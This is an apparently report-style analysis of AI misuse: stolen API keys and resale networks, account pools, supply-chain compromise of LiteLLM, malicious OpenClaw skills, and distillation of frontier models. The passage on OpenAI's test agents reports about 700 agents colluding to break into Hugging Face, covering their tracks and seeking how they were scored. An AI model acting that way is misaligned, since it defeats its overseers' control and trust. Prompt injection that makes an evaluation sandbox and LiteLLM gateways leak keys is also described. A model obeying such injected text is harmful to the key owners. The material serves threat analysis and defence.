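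A single account can also reveal a much larger organisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

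In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant needed only a single Claude subscription, but the project also needed an agency with access to the networks and a use for the results. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude, but the platform kept running because it uses models on the agency's own computers.

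### Lone and organised users compared

| | Lone user | Organised campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The user's own, such as money or a political cause | Those of a superior, an agency or a client |
| Staffing | One person with agents | Several operators, or one who works for an organisation |
| Persistence | The hacktivist's campaign ran for about a month on stolen API keys | Colleagues can resume the work; the Iranian bylines appeared over 15 months |
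| Autonomy | From simple chat to agents that run for hours or days | The same range |
| Results | The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets | GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about 30; GTG-20006 stole email from at least eight organisations |

The hacktivist succeeded against a third of the targets, probably a larger share than GTG-1002 managed. But a political party's website is usually easier to attack than a large technology company, so the higher success rate doesn't show greater skill. The companies that reported these cases publish their most notable ones, so the table can't show what a typical lone user or organised group achieves.

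AI agents have narrowed some of the differences between individuals and organised groups by doing work that once required colleagues. But they can't give someone working alone a superior who sets priorities or a customer who can act on the results. An intelligence service may use a stolen drone design for years, whereas a lone thief has to find a buyer.

Anthropic concludes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", and much of the evidence supports this. In its study of banned accounts, the least skilled actors used nearly as many techniques as the most skilled. The Chinese security offices did technically simple work despite being part of a powerful state. But sophistication is still some evidence of who is responsible. A campaign that reaches its targets through hotel Wi-Fi companies, phone malware and hijacked WhatsApp accounts looks more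 like the work of a state than of a lone activist, even if agents make such a campaign easier to imitate.

Anthropic says the main difference between state and non-state attackers is now their intent. But investigators have to infer intent from the choice of targets and the use of the stolen data. For the Changsha group, the military documents and the Chinese retailer suggest different motives. Instructions from a superior or a report addressed to an official would be much better evidence, and investigators found such material in several of the influence and surveillance cases.

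## How do offenders get access to the models?

When an AI company bans an offender, it closes an account. The offender may still get back to a model by opening another account, drawing on a pool of disposable ones, using somebody else's stolen access, or running an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on their own machines. These sources differ in who pays and who can cut the user off:

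| Source of access | Who pays for the computing | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | The user | The AI company |
| Pool of disposable accounts | The pool's users, often with help from free trials | The AI company, if it finds the accounts |
| Stolen API key | The key's owner | The owner or the AI company |
| Open-weight model | The user, who needs suitable hardware | No AI company |

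An ordinary account is enough to do a lot of harm. The consultant who designed Mali's surveillance platform needed only one Claude subscription. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in China, Russia and Iran can't reach OpenAI's API directly, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Official prices also put off students and small developers. Unofficial sellers therefore have many customers who only want a cheaper or otherwise unavailable model, and offenders can buy from the same sellers.

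### Pools of disposable accounts

In May 2026, Google described two China-linked groups that were trying to get large amounts of anonymous access to AI models. UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a relay, a server that passes users' requests on to an AI company under the relay's own accounts or keys. This relay combined several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so the group could share their cost and keep working if it lost one.

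Pools also make offenders harder to recognise. Providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and a pool can spread one person's requests across a dozen accounts or mix several people's requests in one. But the requests all pass through the relay, which can leave a different trace. Google recommends that AI companies look for network data associated with such relays. The software also has ordinary uses, such as letting a developer manage several paid models in one place, so having it is weak evidence of bad intent.

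### Why thieves want API keys

Anthropic argues that a stolen key gives a thief "loot" to sell, "compute" to run attacks at the owner's expense, and "cover", because the records point to the owner. A stolen credit card also has the first two advantages, but a key makes the thief's activity look like that of a legitimate business.

Offenders have used keys in all of these ways. The hacktivist with 42 targets wrote a tool that switched between stolen keys, so that the attack requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they moved their own work onto those keys. Other criminals steal only AI access and sell it to brokers, who often supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers use each key until it runs out, then replace it.

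A thief can't get the full benefit of the money, the free computing and the cover all at once, though. Heavy use brings in more money, but the owner will notice the bill, and the thief will then lose both the free computing and the cover. A spy who sends a few hundred requests a day could keep a stolen key much longer than a reseller with thousands of customers.

Many stolen keys were exposed by their owners by mistake. Anthropic says that customers most commonly expose keys in public code, phone apps, websites and chatbots, where thieves constantly search for them. Thieves also use password-stealing malware, and some exploit flaws in AI software. In February 2026, Google reported that attackers regularly steal keys from two relay platforms popular with users in countries with censorship. People who use an unofficial service to get around a block may therefore lose their keys to the same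 market.

The account's owner usually pays for what the thief uses. Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that many AI providers set no limit on usage and send the bill later. The victim might not notice the theft until the thief has used a huge amount of computing, and has little chance of getting the money back. Spending limits and alerts would reduce these losses, but a company that relies on AI may not want a limit to cut off its service on a busy day.

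### What stolen access sells for

Security firms call this kind of theft "LLMjacking". According to the cloud security company Sysdig, researchers published the first documented cases in mid-2024. Early thieves took cloud passwords from systems they had broken into and checked which language models the passwords gave access to.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes a more developed trade, in which services it calls "LLM Mixers" collect stolen keys and sell subscriptions to people who never see the keys. When a subscriber sends a request, the mixer forwards it under a victim's key and returns the answer.

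*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports Google's findings on Jet Night, a mixer that charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of advanced models. In one incident, an attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 per second. Google estimates that Jet Night's use of one victim's account cost nearly $1 million. The victims in Google's investigations included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and some incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

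The victim's bill is a poor measure of the seller's income, which may be fairly small even when the victim's loss is large. Jet Night would have needed roughly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to take in $1 million. It could offer unlimited use at that price because it didn't pay for the computing, and its customers probably used far more than they would have bought at the official price.

Unit 42 also describes cases in which thieves added accidentally exposed credentials to resale services within minutes, leading to nearly a million dollars in charges. Neither account names the victims, so Unit 42 and Google could be describing the same incident.

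Unit 42 calls the resale services "transfer stations" and found many of them advertising on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. These services can send tens of millions of requests a day. Unit 42 argues that a seller can't profit by buying access at full price and reselling it at a discount, which is why many turn to stolen credentials. But a discount doesn't prove theft, because a seller can also cut costs by exploiting free trials, sharing accounts among customers, or supplying a cheaper model than the one advertised.

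### Who does the work

Offenders in this trade have begun to specialise. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that some groups break into companies while others run the resale services. In one investigation, Google saw two separate sets of operators work together to break into a company's AI systems and make money from them, which is coordination in the strict sense.

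An earlier campaign also seems to have had specialists. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which the security company Pillar Security discovered between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar linked three threat actors in a supply chain for finding exposed AI systems, checking that they worked and selling access to them. Pillar's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Because these were attacks on decoys, the figure doesn't measure how many real companies the attackers stole from.

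Some thieves put stolen access to several uses. TechRadar reports that one intruder used a victim's cloud account to host agents and a relay, and offered several companies' models under the invented name D1337-KAIROS. Another group, UNC6993, used stolen access to try to create more keys and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. A thief who can create new keys can use or sell them, so cancelling the first stolen key may not end the theft.

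### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Court papers describe one service that supplied access in unusual detail. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. It sued in Virginia that December, in a case Law360 lists as *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). According to CyberScoop, Microsoft initially knew the ten defendants only by their websites and tools, and thought at least three of the service's providers lived outside the United States.

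Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, names four people and divides the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, into suppliers and users. It alleges that a person in Iran, known online as Fiz, controlled the website and code for a program called de3u, which gave users a simple form for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A relay added the stolen keys and passed the requests to Microsoft's cloud, so users didn't have to find a key or write any code.

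Three other named defendants, in Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam, allegedly had stolen credentials and their own versions of the relay software. Some versions worked with other companies' AI services, including Google's. Microsoft also identified suppliers in Austria and Illinois without naming them. It dropped its claims against the one in Illinois, at least for now, to avoid complications if criminal proceedings followed. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* mentions another American member, in Florida.

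The remaining seven defendants were users. Microsoft alleges that four made harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used the stolen access but did not appear to break Microsoft's content rules. According to the complaint, the network produced thousands of harmful images. De3u was designed to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting users' prompts and to report when the service rejected one. The system could also remove the hidden data that marked an image as AI-generated.

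Microsoft calls this "hacking-as-a-service". It doesn't know exactly how the suppliers got all the keys, and it is unclear how closely they worked together. The complaint says they ran the infrastructure jointly, but their use of versions of the same relay is weaker evidence of cooperation, since separate operators can copy and adapt one program.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the company sued to stop the defendants, dismantle their operation and deter others. In January 2025, a judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme. Law360's listing mentions this order but no judgment or settlement, so most of what is known about the network remains Microsoft's allegation. Google's findings from November 2026 suggest the lawsuit did not deter the wider trade.

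### Sellers who cheat their customers

People who buy stolen or unofficial access can't easily complain if they get something else. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers that included someone using the name "kl1zy", took advantage of this. It advertised cheap access to Claude, which Anthropic says was "neither cheap nor actually Claude". The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and the software it had given them stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

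GTG-50021 could profit from the same customer several times, by charging for access, supplying another model and selling the customer's real Claude account. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the group deceived or how much it earned. Anthropic also describes a similar scheme in which a malicious program stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thieves any new login it found, so changing the password didn't solve the problem.

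Selling one model under another's name seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial services offering access to models that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. The team tested 24 connections from three services by comparing their answers with those of known models. Eleven failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official model.

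The substitution could make the answers a buyer gets much less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the unofficial ones. Zhang and colleagues caution that a different result doesn't show which model produced it, and that even a match with another model's "fingerprint" isn't proof. They also chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14. Four of the 17 had closed by the time they finished writing.

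### "Independent" criminal AI and open-weight models

The seller of Xanthorox advertised it to criminals as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages on its own. Google's investigators found that it was a set of open-source tools connected to several commercial models, including Gemini. Google shut down the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

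The finding supports what many experienced forum members already suspect, that criminal chatbots are often mainstream products with a new name. It also means Xanthorox's customers had less privacy than the advertisements promised, because their requests went to the companies they were presumably trying to avoid. Google concludes that threat actors struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones. That makes sense, since training a competitive model takes far more money and expertise than putting a new interface on someone else's.

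Offenders can download an open-weight model instead of training their own. They can then remove its safeguards, and no AI company can ban them from using it or read their requests. That is why Mali's surveillance platform survived Anthropic's ban on its designer.

But the user needs suitable hardware and enough skill to set up the model, and may get weaker results. Few of the criminal forum listings in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* involved models without safeguards. That could mean few offenders want such models, or that those who do can download them for free.

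### What a lone buyer depends on

This market makes it harder to separate individuals from organised groups. Someone who pays Jet Night $60 may plan and carry out a crime alone, but depends on an organised supply chain of people who steal the keys, run the relay and replace each key that stops working. People who rented hijacked computers or bought phishing kits already depended on others in this way.

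Such a buyer isn't necessarily coordinating with the suppliers. The buyer may not know where the access comes from, and the seller may not know what it is used for. The two groups that Google saw working together to rob and exploit one company are a much clearer case of coordination.

Some individuals get access without a supplier, as the hacktivist did by searching for exposed keys. Beginners are less likely to be able to do this and more likely to need a reseller. They are also the easiest customers to cheat, because they may not notice that the answers come from a weaker model. The trials of AI's benefits gave participants the real models, so beginners who buy access on this market may gain less than the trials suggest.

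Resellers also make offenders harder to count. An AI company can mistake a hundred unrelated customers for one busy account, or one person using a pool of accounts for a dozen people. Shutting down a reseller could interrupt many offenders at once, but only until they find another.

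## Have AI companies and AI software come under coordinated attack?

Thieves who steal API keys mostly want to use a model or sell access to it. Whether anyone attacks the models, the companies that build them or the software around them is a separate question. Until early 2026, the best-known public findings came from Google, which had looked for such attacks and reported that it hadn't seen any. Those findings are narrower than they sound, and several later incidents fall outside their scope.

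### What Google had not seen

Google's January 2025 study of government-backed groups found no distinctive prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model misbehave through the text it receives. The groups did try to get round safeguards, but Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, which summarises the study, calls these attempts "largely unsuccessful". The finding mainly concerns jailbreaks, so it has little bearing on whether anyone was attacking AI companies or their software.

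Google's February 2026 report addressed the question more directly, but it gave two answers that differ in scope. In the summary, Google says it has "not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" from APT groups. Later, it says that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models from "tracked APT or information operations (IO) actors". The second statement adds propagandists and a time period but leaves out products such as chatbot apps.

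Google doesn't define "direct". It discusses distillation under the heading "Direct Model Risks", which suggests that querying a model in order to copy it counts as a direct attack, but it also contrasts distillation with the direct attacks it didn't see. Either way, "direct" probably excludes attacks on a software library that connects a customer's program to Gemini, or on an outside firm that tests models. It might also exclude bribing an employee.

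A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at the time. The term excludes smaller models and most models that people download and run themselves. It also excludes agents when an attacker targets their tools and permissions without touching the underlying model.

"Tracked" limits the finding to groups that Google's analysts have already identified, so it leaves out any state group that nobody has noticed. The finding also doesn't cover criminals, rival companies or dishonest employees, and Google did report frequent distillation by private companies and researchers. Google can examine a break-in at a competing AI company if that company hires Mandiant, but otherwise it depends on what the company chooses to share.

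In May 2026 Google made a different claim, that threat actors had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". This covers all attackers, including criminals, whom the February finding left out. But it is only about success, so intelligence services and others could still have been trying and failing. Google added that attackers were increasingly targeting the software around the models, which it considers easier to break into.

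### The parts of an AI system

A company that uses Claude or Gemini relies on a good deal besides the model, and an attacker can start with any of it:

| Layer | What an attacker could gain | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training | A private copy of the model, or a hidden change in how it behaves | No theft in Google's or Anthropic's cases |
| The hosted service and the AI company's own systems | Use of unreleased models, customers' data, company secrets | GTG-50020's failed attempts to reach a pre-release Claude model; the break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
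| Connecting software, including gateways, add-ons and test systems | Keys and passwords from many organisations at once | TeamPCP's compromise of LiteLLM; malicious add-ons for OpenClaw; GTG-50020's attack on an evaluation system |
| Customers' keys and agents | Free use of a model, and whatever the agent is allowed to reach | Key theft by ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist with 42 targets |

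A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. The AI company can't disable stolen weights the way a customer can quickly cancel a stolen API key. Tampering with training could be just as serious, because the change would reach everyone who uses the model.

The lower layers are less valuable individually but much more exposed. An AI company can keep its weights on a small number of well-guarded computers, but it can't protect in the same way the keys that thousands of customers put into their own programs, or a free library that volunteers maintain and those programs use.

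Incidents often cross layers. A malicious add-on for an agent, for example, is part of the connecting software, but it does its damage on the customer's computer. The layer where an attack begins therefore isn't enough to establish what the attacker wanted.

Two questions help to sort the incidents. The first is whether separate actors knowingly worked together, which makes an attack coordinated rather than only organised. The second is whether the AI system was the attacker's goal or a means to something else. If ordinary software holding the same passwords would have served the attacker equally well, AI was probably incidental.

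### TeamPCP and LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets developers use models from many companies through one connection. A business might use it to send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model without writing separate code for each. LiteLLM needs the business's keys for all of those models, so a thief who gets into it may find keys to several AI companies' models in one place.

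In late March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular projects on GitHub, including LiteLLM, which the company BerriAI develops. According to Google, the others included Trivy, a program that checks software for known flaws, and projects connected with the security company Checkmarx.

The group got in through compromised packages on PyPI, the public library of Python code, and through harmful changes that it proposed to the projects themselves. It then added SANDCLOCK, a program that steals passwords and keys. SANDCLOCK ran on the computers that automatically build and test new versions of software. These computers often hold powerful keys because they need permission to fetch code and publish the result. Google says the secrets TeamPCP took included keys for Amazon's cloud and access tokens for GitHub.

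This kind of attack spreads because developers trust the projects they build on. A company with a secure network can still run an attacker's code if it updates a library while that library is compromised. Mandiant responded to many break-ins linked to the campaign, though Google doesn't give the number of victims.

TeamPCP made money from the stolen keys by partnering with ransomware gangs and groups that extort companies over stolen data. The campaign therefore meets the test of coordination, since separate criminal groups knowingly worked together. But the partnerships Google describes concern how the keys were used after they were stolen. Google doesn't say that the partners helped tamper with the software or chose which projects to attack.

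The attackers mostly used AI software to reach other targets. The named projects are all widely used by developers, who give them access to valuable systems, and two of them, Trivy and Checkmarx, have no special connection to AI. Google describes TeamPCP's targeting of AI software as a means of "initial access", the first step into a victim's network. The keys Google names would be just as useful to a thief with no connection to LiteLLM.

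Even so, attacking LiteLLM could have consequences that attacking another library wouldn't. Google warns that the incident could expose large numbers of AI keys, and that an intruder could turn a company's own AI tools against it. For example, if an employee assistant can search every contract and email in the business, an intruder who controls it could find valuable documents without knowing where they are stored. Google doesn't report that TeamPCP did this.

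Other attackers have targeted individual installations of LiteLLM, rather than changing the software at its source as TeamPCP did. Anthropic saw several actors use prompt injection against services that offer AI models to their own customers through LiteLLM. The injected instructions led the services to reveal the production keys (those in use for real customers) in their cloud systems. Anthropic doesn't connect these actors with TeamPCP or with each other. They may have independently noticed that a gateway with many keys is a valuable target.

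### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, usually with wide access to files and programs. Users can add "skills", which are packages of instructions and code for new tasks. Anyone can install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

In early February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, reported that some of these skills were disguised as useful add-ons but contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised code and commands on the user's computer. According to Google, a harmful skill could download more malware, look for private data and send it to the attacker.

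Criminals have long disguised malware as browser extensions and phone apps. Disguising it as a skill for an AI agent is more dangerous because the skill can use permissions that the user has already granted the agent. Phones generally limit what a new app can reach until the owner agrees, but people give an agent broad access from the start because it can't do much for them otherwise.

Google also describes skills that weren't meant to cause harm but handled passwords carelessly. A malicious skill, ordinary password-stealing malware or a prompt injection could pick up those passwords, so an attacker doesn't always need to publish a package. Anthropic's September report mentions prompt injection of OpenClaw installations as one of the methods opportunistic hackers use.

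OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. The scanner checks what the code does and whether the package contains unsafe instructions, and the marketplace then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This should stop crude malware, but other skills are harder to judge. A skill that backs up a user's documents has to read private files and send them to another computer, and a skill that steals documents would do the same. Google acknowledges that harmful packages are difficult to tell from legitimate ones.

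There is no good evidence that these attacks were coordinated. Google names no group behind the packages and calls this way of infecting people "opportunistic". Many packages with similar tricks could come from one gang, or from dozens of people who had the same idea when OpenClaw became popular. Shared servers or reused code would help tell these explanations apart, but Google doesn't report any.

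On the second test, the agent was again a way in. The hidden routines targeted the user's computer and data, and the attackers would presumably have used any other popular program with the same access. But AI contributed more here than in TeamPCP's case. TeamPCP could have taken the same kind of cloud keys through a library that had nothing to do with AI, while a harmful skill depends on people letting agents act on instructions and code from strangers.

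### GTG-50020 and the pre-release model

An attacker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had a clearer interest in AI itself. This is the Russian-speaking criminal who stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted at least $1.5 million for it. GTG-50020 broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms and then, according to Anthropic, used the same methods against the AI industry.

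The first AI target was a vendor that ran an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for testing AI systems. GTG-50020 inserted malicious instructions into the material that the sandbox processed. These instructions caused the sandbox to disclose the credentials it held, including the vendor's production keys for models from several companies. Isolation didn't protect the keys because they were inside the sandbox with the model that read the instructions.

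GTG-50020's software immediately switched from the actor's own keys to the stolen ones. It then continued to attack the vendor and unrelated targets, so the vendor was paying for part of the attack on itself.

A second campaign from the same servers attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. GTG-50020 had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes for each company. It had automated much of this work. In one system, the operator defined what to attack at each target, and several agents then looked for weaknesses in parallel. The software retested their findings before adding them to a report. In another system, agents attacked web applications without supervision and exploited the flaws they found on live systems.

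Anthropic says GTG-50020's stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and all failed. Anthropic reports that the actor never broke into Anthropic's systems and that the stolen keys all came from customers. It doesn't say how many of the 30 companies lost keys or data, so the campaign may have done a lot of damage even though the actor didn't get access to the model.

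The attack on a vendor makes sense as a way to reach an unreleased model. AI companies give some outside evaluators and trusted partners early access to test models before release. Anthropic says other groups have also tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Even an AI company that protects its own computers well may depend on the security of a much smaller firm.

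If GTG-50020 had succeeded, it would have gained less than by stealing the model's weights. It could have sent the model requests and read its answers, as a customer does, and Anthropic could have ended that access by closing the account or cancelling the key, if it noticed. Anthropic doesn't explain why the actor wanted the model. A more capable model might have been better at hacking, or the actor might have sold exclusive access to other criminals for a high price, which would fit its record.

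GTG-50020 is the clearest case of an attacker whose goal was an AI system. It wanted an unreleased Claude model, which no hotel or bank could have supplied. Anthropic also had better evidence than usual, since it cites a goal the actor stated rather than inferring one from the list of victims. The keys are a mixed case, because GTG-50020 wanted them partly for the computing power and partly as a step towards the model.

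But Anthropic describes a single actor and mentions no partners, though it doesn't say how many people were involved. The campaign was planned and persistent, so a company among the 30 might still reasonably have called it a coordinated attack on the industry. TeamPCP's campaign gives the opposite result on both tests, because several groups cooperated and there is little sign that they cared about AI.

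Anthropic is also the only source for the case, and it was the intended victim. It is in the best position to know whether anyone reached its systems, but it has a reason to emphasise that nobody did. The 30 companies could confirm much of the story, but Anthropic doesn't name them.

The case doesn't contradict Google's February finding, because GTG-50020 is a criminal, not an APT, and the part of the attack that worked was on a vendor's test system, not directly on a frontier model. The finding is narrow enough to be compatible with an attack on about 30 AI companies.

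### The break-in by OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, calls it the first time that rogue OpenAI models had escaped human instructions and covered their tracks. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. This was therefore a coordinated attack on an AI platform, but there was no human threat actor, and the agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The incident is closer to an accident in AI development than to crime or espionage.

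### Have states attacked the AI laboratories?

Google's finding about APTs covers 2025, and concern about state espionage has grown considerably since then. The Next Web's *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from 24 November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where it develops its most advanced AI.

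These precautions show that the companies take the threat seriously, but they are weak evidence of actual attacks, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would want good security even if nobody had tried to attack it yet.

Anthropic went further in the document it filed before selling shares to the public in November. It wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. False claims in such a filing can have legal consequences. But that sentence doesn't identify who sent the applicants, if anyone did, and people also use false identities to get well-paid jobs they couldn't otherwise get. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees, but it described this as a risk, not as something that had happened.

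In October, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI dismissed the engineer. The Financial Times includes the case in its account of state espionage, but the engineer has only been charged, and the device alone doesn't show whether the recordings were meant for a foreign government, a competitor, a journalist or a personal dispute. If a court finds that a government was behind it, this would be a coordinated attack by the engineer and that government to obtain an AI company's secrets.

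One state-linked campaign used an AI company's name without attacking the company. The security firm Proofpoint described a group called TA419, which it links to China based on the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). From July it impersonated two former US officials and invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or tried to get the recipients' passwords.

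TA419 approached fewer than ten people, who worked on subjects such as AI regulation and export controls. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers were interested in how the United States makes AI policy and weren't trying to steal technology. The campaign was organised espionage about AI, but it didn't target an AI system or use one to reach its targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

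Outsiders have shown that it is possible to break into a leading AI laboratory. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three security researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with help from Claude. The three worked together to target an AI company, but they were researchers, and the episode isn't evidence of espionage. It matters here because an intelligence service has far more people and money than they did.

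None of these cases is a documented attempt by a state to steal a model's weights. One possible reason is that a rival can learn a lot by questioning a model through ordinary access. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese firms of doing this, "likely with Chinese government awareness". But this method, called distillation, copies only some of a model's abilities, so rivals still have a reason to steal the weights.

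States may also have tried without anyone publishing it, or succeeded without anyone noticing. A Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), makes this harder to dismiss. Two people familiar with security reviews told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for how well a company protects its model weights. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) describes both as below level 3.

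A company at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs and other attackers without government backing. Only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state hackers. If the ratings are right, GTG-50020's failure to get into Anthropic is roughly what one would expect, and it is weak evidence of how a skilled intelligence service would do.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report. But in its August risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic concedes much of what RAND found. It treats highly capable insiders, and state attackers who chain together new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic adds that no other leading developer meets that standard either, and that it is investing heavily to do so.

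A security rating measures how hard it would be to steal a model's weights and can't show whether anyone has tried. But a low rating makes the lack of reported thefts weaker evidence that none has happened, because a company that can't reliably keep out a state's hackers may also fail to notice them, particularly if they only copy files. A spy could then use the copied weights for years without the company finding out.

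## Can a model be attacked without a break-in?

A rival that can't get a model's weights can still buy access to the model, ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. A propagandist can try to influence chatbots without even having an account, by filling the web with false articles for them to find. Researchers and companies have reported large campaigns of both kinds, but the evidence is much stronger for training on a model's answers than for filling the web with false articles.

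### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer to each question. After enough examples, the student also answers new questions more as the teacher would. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Google sells cloud services for distillation.

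A student model often learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its final answer. Knowing only that the answer to a maths problem is 12 does little to help the student solve the next one. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and providers often show users only a summary of that reasoning, partly to make copying harder. Distillers therefore work hard to get the full version.

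In February 2026, Google described a campaign of this kind in which an unnamed sender gave Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. The prompts specified which language Gemini should reason in. Because they covered a wide range of tasks, Google thought the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning.

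A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. In reinforcement learning, the student tries many answers and training favours those that score well, so a reliable grader is useful even if none of its own text ends up in the training data.

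### Why distillers need many accounts

A student model needs examples of every skill it is meant to learn, which can mean millions of requests. One account that sent them all would soon hit usage limits, and the provider could end the campaign by banning it. Chinese companies, which can't buy Claude directly, often use the same "transfer stations" as other customers. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed among those of unrelated customers.

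Spreading the requests across many accounts can make each account look ordinary. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of using almost 25,000 accounts to have more than 28.8 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. If all the accounts were active throughout, each averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy office worker could easily exceed.

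One request for an expert data analysis with full reasoning is unremarkable, but the pattern stands out when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations that all exercise the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose traffic looks like that of a whole enterprise.

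These signs are better evidence of automation than of purpose. A company testing its own product on Claude might also send thousands of similar prompts. Evidence of who sent the prompts is more informative, and Anthropic says it had some for each of the three companies it accused in February. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and data attached to Moonshot AI's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

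Providers can do more than ban accounts. Google has defences that make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, and the three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

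### What Anthropic has counted

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Its September report accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Accounts mentioned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
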